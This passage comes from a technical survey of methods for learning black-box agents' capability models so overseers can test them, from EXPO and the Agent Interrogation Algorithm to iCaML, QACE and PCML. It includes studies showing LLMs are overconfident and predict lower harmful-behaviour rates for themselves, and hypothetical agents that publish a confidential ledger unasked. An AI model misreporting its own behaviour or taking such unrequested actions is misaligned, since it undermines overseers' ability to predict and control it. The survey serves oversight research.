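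### Earlier learners that ran their own tests

*Learning by Experimentation* (Gil, 1994) describes how EXPO repairs an incomplete action model. For example, the model for opening a door might lack the precondition that the door is unlocked, so its prediction fails when the robot tries a locked door. EXPO then looks up what was true every time the action succeeded, treats each of these facts as a possible missing precondition, and runs experiments to find the right one. If a fact changes unexpectedly, EXPO treats every action since it last observed that fact as a possible cause, and repeats those actions while monitoring the fact.

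Gil tested EXPO on models with up to half of their preconditions or effects removed. In one experiment, the planner could solve every test problem after 40 training problems, although EXPO had not found all the missing preconditions.

EXPO learns only from wrong predictions. It may never remove a spurious precondition such as small(f), because a planner that uses the model will not try to publish a large file. In *GLIB*, Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2020) object that nothing directs such methods towards unexplored situations. Their method, GLIB, picks a combination of facts that has not occurred before and an action to run once the agent has brought those facts about. In the office store, it might pick the large ledger being both approved and backed up, followed by publish(ledger), which would test whether a file must be small to be published.

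GLIB plans for these goals with the model it is still learning, which may contain mistakes. A plan that fails still provides useful data. But the model may also wrongly rule out every plan, for instance by treating small(f) as a precondition of approve, so GLIB takes a random action after a set number of unsuccessful attempts to find a plan. Chitnis and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the learned model converges to the true one with probability one. GLIB also outperformed EXPO and several other methods on six tasks.

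*Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning* (2021) presents OLAM, which updates its model while executing plans because random behaviour is unlikely to produce the specific plans that reveal some preconditions. More recent work applies active learning to richer models. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that involve numbers. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* chooses experiments based on how uncertain the current model is.

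In these methods, the agent explores to improve its own model. An overseer usually cannot add such a procedure to an agent somebody else built, so the overseer needs a way to test the agent from outside.

### The Agent Interrogation Algorithm

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019; published at AAAI in 2021) presents the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, which learns a black-box agent's action model by questioning the agent. The agent only has to run a given plan in a simulator. The overseer supplies a list of predicates and a way to check each one in a simulator state, and the agent's developer supplies the names and parameters of its actions. The agent does not need to know the predicates.

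There are far too many possible models to test one at a time. An action's precondition can require a proposition to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, and the action can make the proposition true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Of these nine combinations, Verma and colleagues exclude the two in which the action makes a proposition true when it already requires it to be true, or false when it already requires it to be false. With seven combinations left for each pair of action and proposition, two actions and five propositions allow 7^(2×5) = 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, models. The office store has three actions and four predicates, which allow 7¹², or about 13.8 billion.

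The algorithm avoids this search by working with partial models, which leave some entries undecided. It starts with an empty model and settles one entry at a time:

1. It picks an undecided entry, such as the role of small(f) in the precondition of publish, and creates three versions of the current partial model. In these, publish requires a small file, requires a file that is not small, or works for either.
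2. It takes two of the versions and looks for a start state and a plan for which they predict different outcomes.
3. It has the agent run the plan from that state in the simulator.
4. It discards any version whose prediction conflicts with the outcome.
5. It repeats this for the other pairs of versions, then moves on to another entry.

Verma and colleagues arrange the partial models in a lattice, with the empty model at the top and one more entry filled in at each level below. Discarding a partial model also discards every model below it with the same mistake, which means three models at the next level, nine at the one after, and so on. In the office store, successfully publishing one large file and one small file would show that size is irrelevant. Those two runs would reduce the 13.8 billion complete models to about 5.9 billion.

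### Designing a distinguishing query

The start state and plan in step 2 form a plan-outcome query. The agent responds with the number of steps it completed and the state in which it stopped. In one of Verma and colleagues' examples, the plan is to load the same package into a truck twice. The agent completes one step and then stops because the package is now in the truck and no longer at the loading point.

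A query is useful only if the two candidate models predict different responses, in which case it distinguishes them. The algorithm finds such queries with an ordinary planner. Call the candidates Mᵢ and Mⱼ. The algorithm builds a planning problem with two copies of every predicate, one for each candidate, and defines each action a as follows:

- The precondition is preᵢ(a) ∨ preⱼ(a), so the planner can use the action if at least one candidate allows it.
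- If both candidates allow the action, each candidate's effects change its own copy of the state.
- If only one candidate allows it, the action sets a special flag, ψ.

The goal is to set ψ or to reach a state in which the two copies of some predicate differ. Any plan that achieves this goal is a distinguishing query. Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem has a solution exactly when such a query exists.

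Suppose Mᵢ requires small(f) for publishing and Mⱼ does not. In a state where the ledger is large, approved and backed up, only Mⱼ allows publish(ledger). That action sets ψ, so the planner returns a one-step plan, which is the test from the beginning of this section.

If the agent completes the whole plan, the algorithm keeps a partial model only if the model predicted that every step would work and if every fact it predicted is present in the final state. The final state may contain other facts without ruling out the model, because a partial model leaves some entries undecided.

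If the agent cannot complete the plan, the algorithm finds a state in which the action does work and varies individual facts to see which matter. It does not discard either model straight away, because both may lack a requirement. If the agent tried to publish a large file with no back-up, for example, and neither model yet included the back-up requirement, the failure would not show whether file size matters.

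### Results

Verma and colleagues first tested the algorithm on agents that used hidden models from ten standard planning domains. They also tested it in two simulated environments, Sokoban and Doors, where states were images and the researchers wrote a classifier to detect each predicate. The algorithm found the correct model in both environments. The table shows the average number of queries for some of the domains. Each predicate-action pair has two entries, one in the precondition and one in the effect.

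| Domain | Predicates, applied to action parameters | Actions | Entries to settle | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |
| Sokoban (images) | 35 | 3 | 210 | 201 |
| Doors (images) | 10 | 2 | 40 | 252 |

These numbers are small compared with the number of possible models, which is about 4.7 trillion even for Gripper. But model size is only a rough guide to the work required, since Doors has the second-fewest entries in the table but needed more queries than Logistics. Time can also become a problem, as Freecell took over two seconds per query on average, while the other nine standard domains took less than 25 milliseconds.

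The researchers compared their algorithm with FAMA, which learns from a fixed set of records. FAMA sometimes produced a nearly correct model sooner, but its accuracy rose and fell as it received more records, so a user would not have known when to stop. The accuracy fluctuated because records that did not cover all of a domain's behaviour led FAMA to add spurious entries. FAMA also ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman, and could not learn the correct model of Termes, which has negative preconditions. Its records were random sequences of three actions, and it might have done better with more informative ones, so the comparison mainly shows the value of choosing tests well.

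### What the guarantee covers

Verma and colleagues prove that the algorithm always terminates and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's own model. If two models give the same response to every plan-outcome query, the algorithm cannot tell them apart and keeps both, but either would correctly predict the outcome of any plan.

The proof requires that the overseer's predicates can express the agent's model in STRIPS form, and that a simulator is available and behaves like the real environment. Verma and Srivastava add that the setting must be deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same result), fully observable (the tester can see every relevant fact) and stationary (nothing changes during the test).

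The choice of start states also matters. In the experiments, the algorithm drew on up to 60 states that it had collected by having the agent take random actions. If a simulated office store contained only small files, random actions would never produce a large one. Unless someone thought to add a large file, small(f) would be as hard to rule out as it is with an ordinary log.

For an overseer, the most serious limitation is that each query prescribes the agent's actions. Suppose agents A, B and C each receive the plan approve(report), back-up(report), publish(report) and carry it out exactly. The results are identical, so the algorithm learns the same model for all three. It would not discover that B gives up after an error message or that C goes on to publish the ledger, because neither agent has a choice to make. If agent D refuses a direct command to back up the ledger, however, the learned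 model will include small(f) as a precondition of back-up. Interrogation can therefore detect limits on the individual actions an agent will perform, but not how it behaves when it receives a task and chooses the actions itself.

### Asking an agent what it would do

Verma and colleagues mention a less demanding alternative for agents that can reliably simulate outcomes themselves. The overseer could ask the agent "what do you think would happen" if it ran a given plan. The learned model would then describe the agent's self-assessment instead of its performance. This shortcut is tempting with an LLM agent, which can answer such questions in plain English without a simulator or any risk to real files.

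But the algorithm treats every answer as correct, so a single wrong one can make it permanently discard the true model. If each answer had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 17 answers for Gripper would be right about 42% of the time, and all 68 for Logistics about 3%.

LLMs predict their own success far less reliably than that. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline each of nine paid tasks, chosen so that each model would succeed at half. They lost a dollar for each failure and could see their earlier results. By the end, every model still predicted a success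 rate above 50%, although some learned to decline more tasks and so earned more.

The gap can be large even after the work is finished. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct:

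| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Overconfidence would be easy to correct if the estimates were reliably higher for successes than for failures. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. Estimates made before the attempt scored between 0.53 and 0.64, and estimates made afterwards scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally.

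Those models are no longer the newest, but later studies have found similar problems. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents predicted a range for the score of each algorithm they wrote. The actual score fell inside the range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the set-up, and most of the scores outside the range were below it. The predictions did not improve during a run.

An overseer also wants to know how an agent will behave, not just whether it will succeed. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested whether models could predict the effect of a change to their prompt, which is close to a distinguishing query. In one arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer, 623, and predicted that inserting a short misleading statement would not change it. With the statement inserted, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten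 trials and Gemini in all ten. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about their typical behaviour on everyday tasks, such as how they respond when they cannot satisfy every constraint. Their answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, against 33.3% for random guessing.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, examined whether such answers contain any information about the particular model. They measured 12 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on nine behavioural tests, and compared several ways of predicting how often each model would behave in a certain way. The correlations below would be 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relationship:

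| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model and questions, but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

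Asking a model about itself was therefore no better than asking it about AI agents in general. On tests of harmful behaviour, models given only a description also predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The frontier models did not do detectably better than smaller ones, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement.

This is discouraging for an overseer who hopes to learn about agent D by asking it. Most agents can back up a large file, so an answer based on agents in general would be that D can too, which would miss the limitation that a description of D needs to include. However, none of these studies tested questions about single commands. An LLM that has read the store's documentation may well answer those correctly, but it would be using knowledge of the store rather than of itself.

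Training may help somewhat. Zeng and colleagues improved the overall ability of three model families to predict their own behaviour, with some transfer to new kinds of question, but the gains did not consistently seem to come from introspection. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour also changes that behaviour, so its answers may partly describe how it behaved before the training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports, more encouragingly, that training an agent's stated confidence on the real outcomes of its attempts can make that confidence a reliable early signal of success or failure.

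A reliable estimate of this kind would help the overseer decide when to involve a human, but it would not explain what success depends on. If D gave itself a 95% chance of publishing the report and a 10% chance of publishing the ledger, the overseer would still have to work out whether the difference came from size, name or something else. The two estimates would at least suggest running the test on large files first. Equally high estimates would not be a good reason to skip the test.

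## From single actions to high-level capabilities, 2021 to 2023

The Agent Interrogation Algorithm prescribes every action in a test, so it cannot distinguish agents A, B and C. To tell them apart, a tester has to set a goal and let the agent choose the actions. Between 2021 and 2023, the Arizona State University group behind the algorithm built several methods that test agents this way. These methods describe the results an agent can bring about rather than the commands it can run.

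### What counts as a capability

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) explains the change with a small video game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, has to defeat a monster called Ganon, collect a key and leave through a door. The software agent that plays Link has five keystrokes. Four move him, and the fifth attacks the monster, picks up the key or opens the door, depending on what is in front of him.

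A list of keystrokes is too fine-grained to be a useful description of this agent. Like the list of commands in the file store, it is also the same for every agent, no matter how well the agent plays.

Verma and colleagues therefore use "actions" for the choices open to an agent at each step, and "capabilities" for the high-level behaviours it can produce through its own planning and learning. A software update can change an agent's capabilities even if its actions stay the same. *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (Srivastava and Verma, 2025) calls the set of low-level actions the agent's "functionality".

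Formally, a capability is written like a STRIPS action, as a pair ⟨pre(c), eff(c)⟩. The precondition and the effect are both lists of predicates from the user's vocabulary, some of them negated. Unlike a STRIPS action, which is a single step, a capability can take any number of steps, and the sequence can differ each time. For example, one capability learned in the game is that if Link is next to a living monster, he can reach a state in which the monster is defeated and its cell is empty.

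In the file store, the conditions for making a private file public differ from agent to agent:

| | Conditions for making a private file public |
|---|---|
| The publish command | approved(f) and backed-up(f) |
| Agent A | None |
| Agent B, which gives up after an error | backed-up(f) |
| Agent D, which backs up only small files | small(f) or backed-up(f) |

Agent A approves the file and backs it up itself. Agent B approves the file but never backs it up, so it succeeds only if a back-up already exists. Agent D needs either a small file or one that somebody else has backed up.

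### How iCaML finds capabilities

Verma and colleagues' method, iCaML (interactive capability model learning), needs a simulator, the user's predicates, and an abstraction function that determines which predicates are true in a simulator state. Srivastava and Verma also list a sampler, which turns a description in the user's terms into a concrete simulator state.

The method begins by looking for candidate capabilities:

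1. It gives the agent random tasks, each with a start state and a goal state, and records the states the agent passes through.
2. It translates every recorded state into the user's predicates.
3. It removes consecutive repeats. For instance, no predicate describes the direction Link is facing, so turning him around leaves the translated state unchanged.
4. It treats each remaining change from one state to the next as a candidate capability, whose provisional effects are the differences between the two states.
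5. It replaces named objects with placeholders and merges the candidates that then match.

The vocabulary therefore determines how large a capability is. If it includes all four of the file store's predicates, the commands approve, back-up and publish each change one fact, so iCaML would list the same three commands again. If it includes only small(f) and public(f), the whole run would become a single change from private to public, but the description could no longer show that the agent supplies its own approval. The implementation lets users name the properties that interest them, which should help, although they would have to know in advance which results matter.

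Next, iCaML works out the conditions and effects of each capability. It uses the query generator from the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, but the plans in its queries are sequences of capabilities instead of sequences of single commands.

The agent can't run such a sequence directly, because "defeat Ganon" is not one of its commands. So iCaML converts the sequence into waypoints, which are concrete states for the agent to pass through. The agent tries to get from each waypoint to the next in the simulator by whatever means it has, and iCaML records only whether the agent succeeds.

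For agent D, one query might start with a large private ledger that has no back-up and ask D to make it public. D would fail, but it would succeed if the ledger were small. iCaML would therefore record small(f) as a condition and leave out approved(f), since D succeeds with unapproved files. The result would accurately describe D for files that start without a back-up, and neither D's log nor the store's rules provided such a description.

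Recording only success or failure misses anything the agent does after reaching the target, such as agent C's publication of the ledger.

### What iCaML guarantees

Verma and colleagues prove that iCaML's final description agrees with all the recorded runs and is "maximally consistent", meaning that adding any condition or effect would contradict a run that some agent matching the records could produce. With unlimited random records, iCaML would find every capability that the vocabulary can express, if each has some chance of appearing.

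These proofs assume a deterministic, fully observable and stationary environment, and a vocabulary that can express the agent's capabilities. They also assume "local connectivity", which means that if two simulator states look the same in the user's vocabulary, the agent's actions can turn either into the other. The file store would violate this assumption if the vocabulary left out small(f). A large file and a small one would then look the same, but no command changes a file's size. Success with one would be no evidence about the other.

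A further theorem establishes that the learned capabilities are "realizable", meaning that from any state that meets the conditions, some sequence of the agent's actions leads to the result. This does not guarantee that the agent would ever choose that sequence. Agent B could run approve, back-up and publish but doesn't, so the theorem alone would not distinguish A from B. The queries would distinguish them, because B has to reach the target through its own choices.

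The result about unlimited records also gives little assurance when an overseer has only a limited number. iCaML can list only capabilities that appeared in the recorded runs, so a capability's absence from the list is weak evidence that the agent lacks it.

### Four games and two kinds of agent

The experiments used the Zelda game and three other grid games. In Cook-Me-Pasta, the agent combines ingredients in the right order. In Escape, it pushes blocks into holes to clear a path to cheese. In Snowman, it assembles a snowman from three pieces. In each game, Verma and colleagues tested search agents, which find routes with the standard A\* search algorithm, and policy agents, which follow handwritten rules.

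Larger grids required more queries for both kinds of agent. Policy agents answered each query faster than search agents, but they almost always needed more queries because the waypoints often did not fit their fixed way of playing. LLM agents may have a similar problem. An agent that can reach a goal in its usual way might fail when a tester makes it take an unusual route, and the failure would be due more to the route than to the goal.

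### Can people use the descriptions?

Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into two equal groups. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda game. One group then read English descriptions of the five keystrokes, and the other read descriptions of six learned capabilities in a similar format. Software generated the capability descriptions from a template for each predicate.

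Both groups then answered the same five questions. Each question showed pictures of the game at the start and at the end, and participants chose which of five options would lead from the first to the second. The options were keystroke sequences for one group and capability sequences for the other. The analysis included 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group, after excluding those who failed a quality check.

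The capability group answered each of the five questions significantly faster (p < 0.05). It also gave more correct answers, but the reported significance test covers only the times.

Part of this advantage comes from the length of the keystroke options. In the paper's sample question, each is a string of about a dozen letters, and participants had to trace Link's position and direction through it. A capability leaves that work to the agent, which is a real benefit, but keystrokes are an easy baseline to beat. A comparison with people who had watched the agent play would be more informative.

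The capability group also chose a short label for each capability from eight options. All 43 participants labelled four of the six capabilities correctly. For going to the door, 91% were correct and the rest chose "go next to wall". For picking up the key, 84% were correct and 16% chose "break key", perhaps because the key disappears from its cell in either case. A similar mistake by an overseer, such as confusing archiving a file with deleting it, could be serious. Later questions used each participant's own labels, so people who chose a wrong label continued to see it.

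The study is good evidence that people can understand half a dozen capability descriptions and plan with them. An overseer would also have to notice a missing condition or judge whether an agent could cause an unwanted result, but the study's questions tested neither. Srivastava and Verma still listed the interpretability of different representations as an open question in 2025.

### QACE and random outcomes

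iCaML assumes that the same attempt always has the same result. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, drop this assumption. Their method, QACE (query-based autonomous capability estimation), learns a probabilistic action model, in which each capability has one precondition and several possible effects with probabilities.

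Their main example is a café robot with a capability called pick-item. It requires a free arm, a charged battery, and the robot and the item to be in the same place. An attempt then has exactly one of three outcomes:

| Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | The robot is holding the item |
| 0.2 | The battery is empty and the item is still in place |
| 0.1 | Nothing changes |

A deterministic description could include only one of these outcomes, and would probably leave out the empty battery.

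The agent has to provide the names and parameters of its capabilities, such as pick-item(location, item), because QACE does not discover them. QACE then learns their conditions and effects. The agent still works out the details of each capability, as the café robot does when it plans its movements.

Random outcomes make repeated runs necessary. A single successful pick-up shows that success is possible, but not how often the battery runs out. Fixed plans also stop working, because the right next step depends on the outcome of the last one. QACE's queries therefore contain a policy, which specifies what to do in each state that might arise. For example, the robot might pick up an item if its arm is empty, carry it to the dishwasher and put it in. A query ⟨s_I, π, G, α, η⟩ consists of a start state, a policy, a stopping condition, a maximum number of steps and a number of repetitions.

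QACE first learns which outcomes are possible, leaving their probabilities for later. Like the earlier methods, it settles one entry at a time. Its queries are policies, which a planner designed for uncertain outcomes generates, and each is guaranteed to reach a point where two candidate versions of the model disagree. Once QACE has settled all the entries, it estimates the probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurred. If the battery ran out in 10 of 50 attempts, the estimate is 0.2.

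### What "correct" means for a probabilistic model

With random outcomes, a model can be right about what is possible but wrong about how likely it is. Verma and colleagues therefore define three properties:

- A model is sound if every outcome it allows can really happen.
- It is complete if it allows every outcome that can really happen.
- It is correct if it is sound and complete and all its probabilities are right.

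A model that gives the battery failure a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.2 could be sound and complete, but an overseer who relied on it would be badly misled. The researchers measure such errors by the variational distance, the average difference between the true and the learned probabilities over a set D of test transitions:

δ = (1/|D|) · Σ |P_true(s′ | s, c) − P_learned(s′ | s, c)|

Here s is the state before an attempt, c is the capability, and s′ is the state afterwards. The distance can be small even when the learned model omits a rare accident. Suppose an agent asked to publish a file also exposes the ledger in 1% of attempts, and the model leaves this out. If the test transitions occur as often as they do in reality, the distance is only about 0.01.

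Verma and colleagues prove that the model QACE builds before estimating probabilities is sound and complete if the tester's predicates are exactly those of the agent's true model. They still claim soundness when some predicates are missing, but their proof shows only that each listed entry is right. A model of agent D that omits small(f) could list only true conditions and still wrongly predict success with a large file that has no back-up.

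The probabilities converge to the true values as η, the number of repetitions, grows without limit, provided the runs are independent and the effects are "identifiable", meaning that in at least one state the tester can tell which effect occurred. In the file store, running publish on an already public file would not show whether the command had worked, but running it on a private file would.

In the experiments, η was five. Each capability appears in at least two queries per predicate, so the café robot, with five predicates, would attempt each capability at least 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 times. Fifty attempts are enough to detect a common problem such as the empty battery, although the estimate of its probability could easily be off by ten percentage points. But an outcome with a 1% probability has about a 60% chance of never appearing in them, and a tester would need about 300 attempts for a 95%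 chance of seeing it at least once. The completeness proof assumes that every effect eventually appears, so in practice the model may omit the rare accidents that most worry an overseer.

### How well QACE worked

Verma and colleagues tested QACE on the café robot, in a simulator that represents every object by its exact position and orientation, and on four agents based on planning-competition problems:

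- a warehouse robot that sometimes destroys the boxes it stacks
- a driver that can get a flat tyre
- a first responder that treats victims of emergencies
- a controller for several lifts

QACE learned from a single problem with at most seven objects, and the researchers tested the resulting model on problems with about twice as many. The variational distance was close to zero for all five agents.

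The experiments compared QACE with two versions of GLIB, the exploration method of Chitnis and colleagues, on every agent except the café robot, whose planning system was incompatible. One version, GLIB-G, eventually stopped improving, and QACE reached the same accuracy with at most 4% as many samples. The other, GLIB-L, ran out of time on the more complex agents. QACE also finished sooner than GLIB on three of the four agents, while GLIB was slightly faster on the warehouse robot.

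GLIB was perhaps an easy baseline to beat, since its designers built it for agents that explore on their own behalf. The competition problems also suited QACE, because their true models already consisted of predicates like those QACE received. An LLM agent contains no such list of predicates for the tester to match.

### Discovering capabilities with random outcomes

iCaML can discover capabilities only if outcomes are deterministic, and QACE can handle random outcomes only if it receives the names of the capabilities. In a 2023 workshop paper, Verma, Karia and colleagues, in *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*, try to remove both restrictions.

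It can be hard to tell whether two observed changes are different capabilities or different outcomes of the same one. Throwing a cup at a wall and placing it gently on a table both start with a cup in the hand, but they are separate capabilities. But in a version of the Zelda game with random outcomes, the same attack can lead to defeating Ganon or to dying. An overseer who saw these two outcomes listed as separate capabilities would not know that trying to defeat Ganon risks dying.

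The new method, SCaDA, has the agent repeat each change several times. It merges two changes only if each sometimes happens when the agent is attempting the other. SCaDA needed 34 queries for the driver, 528 for Zelda, 592 for Escape and 849 for *Montezuma's Revenge*. Only the driver had a known true model for comparison, and SCaDA learned the driver's two capabilities correctly whenever the initial records covered enough of its behaviour.

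### The remaining restrictions

In all three methods, a precondition is a list of requirements that must all hold, so it cannot express agent D's real condition, small(f) or backed-up(f). iCaML could represent this condition with two entries, one for small files and one for files that already have a back-up, if the records included both. In QACE, a single named capability for publishing a file would have one precondition, and the precondition learned would depend on the start state. The file's size would seem irrelevant if the file already had a back-up, and essential if it did not.

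QACE also treats only the outcomes as random, so whether a capability can run depends entirely on its precondition. When an LLM agent fails to publish a file, the tester may not know whether the agent lacked something it needed, refused the task or was unlucky. If an agent succeeds with large files half the time, it has about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, and a tester who saw those failures might wrongly add small(f) to the preconditions. If the agent succeeds only one time in five, the chance rises to 33%.

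Finally, the agent must not change. The search algorithms and handwritten rules in these experiments stayed the same, but an overseer would have to repeat the tests whenever a developer replaced an LLM agent's language model or edited its instructions. Even for an agent as simple as the café robot, each round of tests would take at least 50 attempts at each capability.

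## Capability models of LLM agents: the first direct tests

Verma and colleagues tested iCaML and QACE on search programs, handwritten rules and simulated robots, but not on LLM agents. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML), which discovers capabilities, as iCaML does, and estimates the probabilities of their outcomes, as QACE does. Three of the agents in the experiments use a language model to choose their actions.

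### What PCML learns

Like iCaML, PCML needs a simulator, a list of predicates and an abstraction function. It also needs a list of objects. It describes each capability with an intent and a set of rules.

An intent is the change the tester asks for, such as making public(ledger) true. PCML collects intents from changes during a random walk through the simulator. If a random command approves the report, approved(report) becomes an intent, and PCML also adds approved(ledger) because the ledger is of the same type. Later tests can add more intents, but PCML, like iCaML, misses any kind of change that never occurs in a run.

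The agent chooses its own commands when it attempts an intent. PCML compares the states at the start and end of the attempt, so it records side effects as well as success. If agent C received the intent public(report), PCML would also record the publication of the ledger, which iCaML would miss. PCML would still miss anything the agent undid before the end, such as a copy of a confidential file that it later deleted.

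Each rule has a condition and one or more possible outcomes, each with a probability. A condition may contain "or", so a single rule can express agent D's condition for publishing a file, small(f) or backed-up(f). A single capability in the earlier methods could not express this.

Like Aineto and Scala's VSLAM, PCML keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic model. Suppose that the ledger is large, the report is small, and agent D attempts public(ledger) 25 times from each of two start states:

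| Start state | Outcomes of the attempts | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| {small(report)} | Ledger approved but not published: 25 | As observed | As observed |
| {small(report), backed-up(ledger)} | Ledger approved and published: 23; only approved: 2 | As observed | As observed |
| {small(report), approved(report), backed-up(ledger)} | Not tested | No outcome | Any outcome observed from the other two states |

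The third state differs from the second only in whether the report is approved, which has nothing to do with the ledger, so a person would probably expect the same result in both. The pessimistic model does not make this assumption, and the optimistic model allows D to succeed or fail because the data rule out neither.

### Finding the next test

Wherever the two models disagree, some data are missing. PCML therefore searches for a sequence of intents that leads from the current state to a disagreement. The search keeps two probability distributions, ρ₁ and ρ₂, one for each model, over the states that the agent may have reached. Each further intent updates both distributions, and the reward is the distance between them. The exact version of the method, PCML-E, uses the total variation distance:

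δ(ρ₁, ρ₂) = ½ Σ |ρ₁(s) − ρ₂(s)|

If one model gives D a 92% chance of publishing the ledger and an 8% chance of only approving it, while the other gives D a 100% chance of only approving it, the distance is 0.92.

There are too many sequences to try them all, so PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. In each simulated state s, it picks the capability c with the highest value of

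Q(s, c) + √2 · √(ln N(s) / N(s, c))

Q(s, c) is the estimated reward, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, c) is the number of times the search has tried c in s. The second term favours capabilities that the search has rarely tried. After 100 visits to s, this term is about 1.5 for a capability tried four times and 0.4 for one tried 50 times.

The other version, PCML-S, follows individual sampled states instead of whole distributions. It rewards reaching a state that only one of the models allows, because a real run that ended there would contradict the other model.

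The search produces a policy for choosing the next intent, and the agent carries out this policy 25 times. PCML adds the results to its data and updates both models. It usually starts the next query from one of the states just reached, favouring those with little data.

In the experiments, a run stopped after 20 consecutive queries added nothing new or when it reached a time limit, which was two days for most environments. A sequence can contain up to 20 intents, so those last 20 queries alone could require 20 × 25 × 20 = 10,000 attempts by the agent. That may be practical for a small model in a simple simulator, but it would take a lot of compute for a large model working on long tasks.

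### What the theorems guarantee

Bramblett and colleagues call a model sound if every transition it allows is in the data, and complete if it allows every transition in the data. For QACE, soundness and completeness were defined relative to the agent's true behaviour, which is a much stronger standard. Under the new definitions, the pessimistic model is both sound and complete. The optimistic model is complete but can't in general be sound, because its purpose is to allow transitions that are not yet in the data. In the paper's first version, the theorem on these properties describes the optimistic model as "sound", but the appendix proof shows that it is complete, and the later proofs rely on completeness.

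The other theorems assume that the given predicates and objects can express the agent's true capability model:

- Some finite set of further observations would make the pessimistic and optimistic models agree on which transitions are possible.
- If the models agree, and the tests have produced every possible effect of every capability in every state, both models match the true one.
- As the number of samples grows without limit, the difference between the learned and true probabilities approaches zero.

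The second theorem requires every effect to have already occurred, which is a strong condition. As with QACE, a rare mistake may never appear during the tests. Both models would then omit it and could agree while being wrong. A further theorem states that agreement alone is enough, but its proof covers only data that already contain every possible transition.

PCML's optimistic model therefore gives an overseer less assurance than VSLAM's. Under VSLAM's assumptions, any result that is unreachable in the optimistic model is truly unreachable, whereas in PCML it may not have happened yet. Agreement between PCML's two models also covers only which transitions are possible, so the transition probabilities may still be inaccurate.

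### The agents and the results

Three of the tested agents use a language model. The first runs on GPT-4.1-mini and moves through MiniGrid, a small grid world. The 7×7 grid contains lava, two locked doors and a key to one of them, and the predicates give the positions of the agent and the key only by quadrant. The second is a simulated robot at a table with four blocks and a cup on it. It follows the SayCan design, in which a language model, here Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chooses among skills such as picking up and placing a yellow block. The third, based on Phi-4-multimodal-instruct, receives a picture of three blocks and a list of legal actions, and picks one of the actions. The researchers also tested a reinforcement-learning agent in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen, and a planning program on several standard problems.

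Nobody knows the true capability model of such an agent, so the researchers compared each learned model with new behaviour from the agent. They recorded 1,000 episodes of 10 to 30 capabilities each and used the learned model to simulate the same capability sequences. They scored the model by variational distance, as in the QACE experiments, but averaged it over every transition that occurred in either the recorded or the simulated runs.

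The only baseline was random exploration, which used the same learning method but chose random sequences of 30 capabilities. Compared with this baseline, PCML-S reduced the variational distance by about 60% in MiniGrid and 20% in SayCan, and PCML-E reduced it by 60% in Overcooked. In Blocksworld, random exploration needed 19 times as many attempts to match PCML's accuracy. Bramblett and colleagues attribute the small gain in SayCan to the agent's randomness, which makes each query less informative. The Phi-4 agent had the same problem, and PCML's early advantage there levelled off.

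These results show that PCML chooses better tests than random selection does. They are less informative about the quality of the final models, since a model can be 60% closer to the truth than a poor one and still be misleading.

The researchers also list some of the behaviour that the models revealed:

| Agent | Request | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, GPT-4.1-mini | Go to the north-west quadrant | Succeeds 10% of the time; picks up a key and opens a door unnecessarily |
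| MiniGrid, GPT-4.1-mini | Get the blue key from the south-west quadrant | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west; fails when it starts near the key |
| SayCan, Llama-3.1-8B | Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeds about 6% of the time; lifts the whole tower 40% of the time; other errors include knocking blocks down |
| Planning program | Place block A | Puts it on C if C is clear, otherwise on B |

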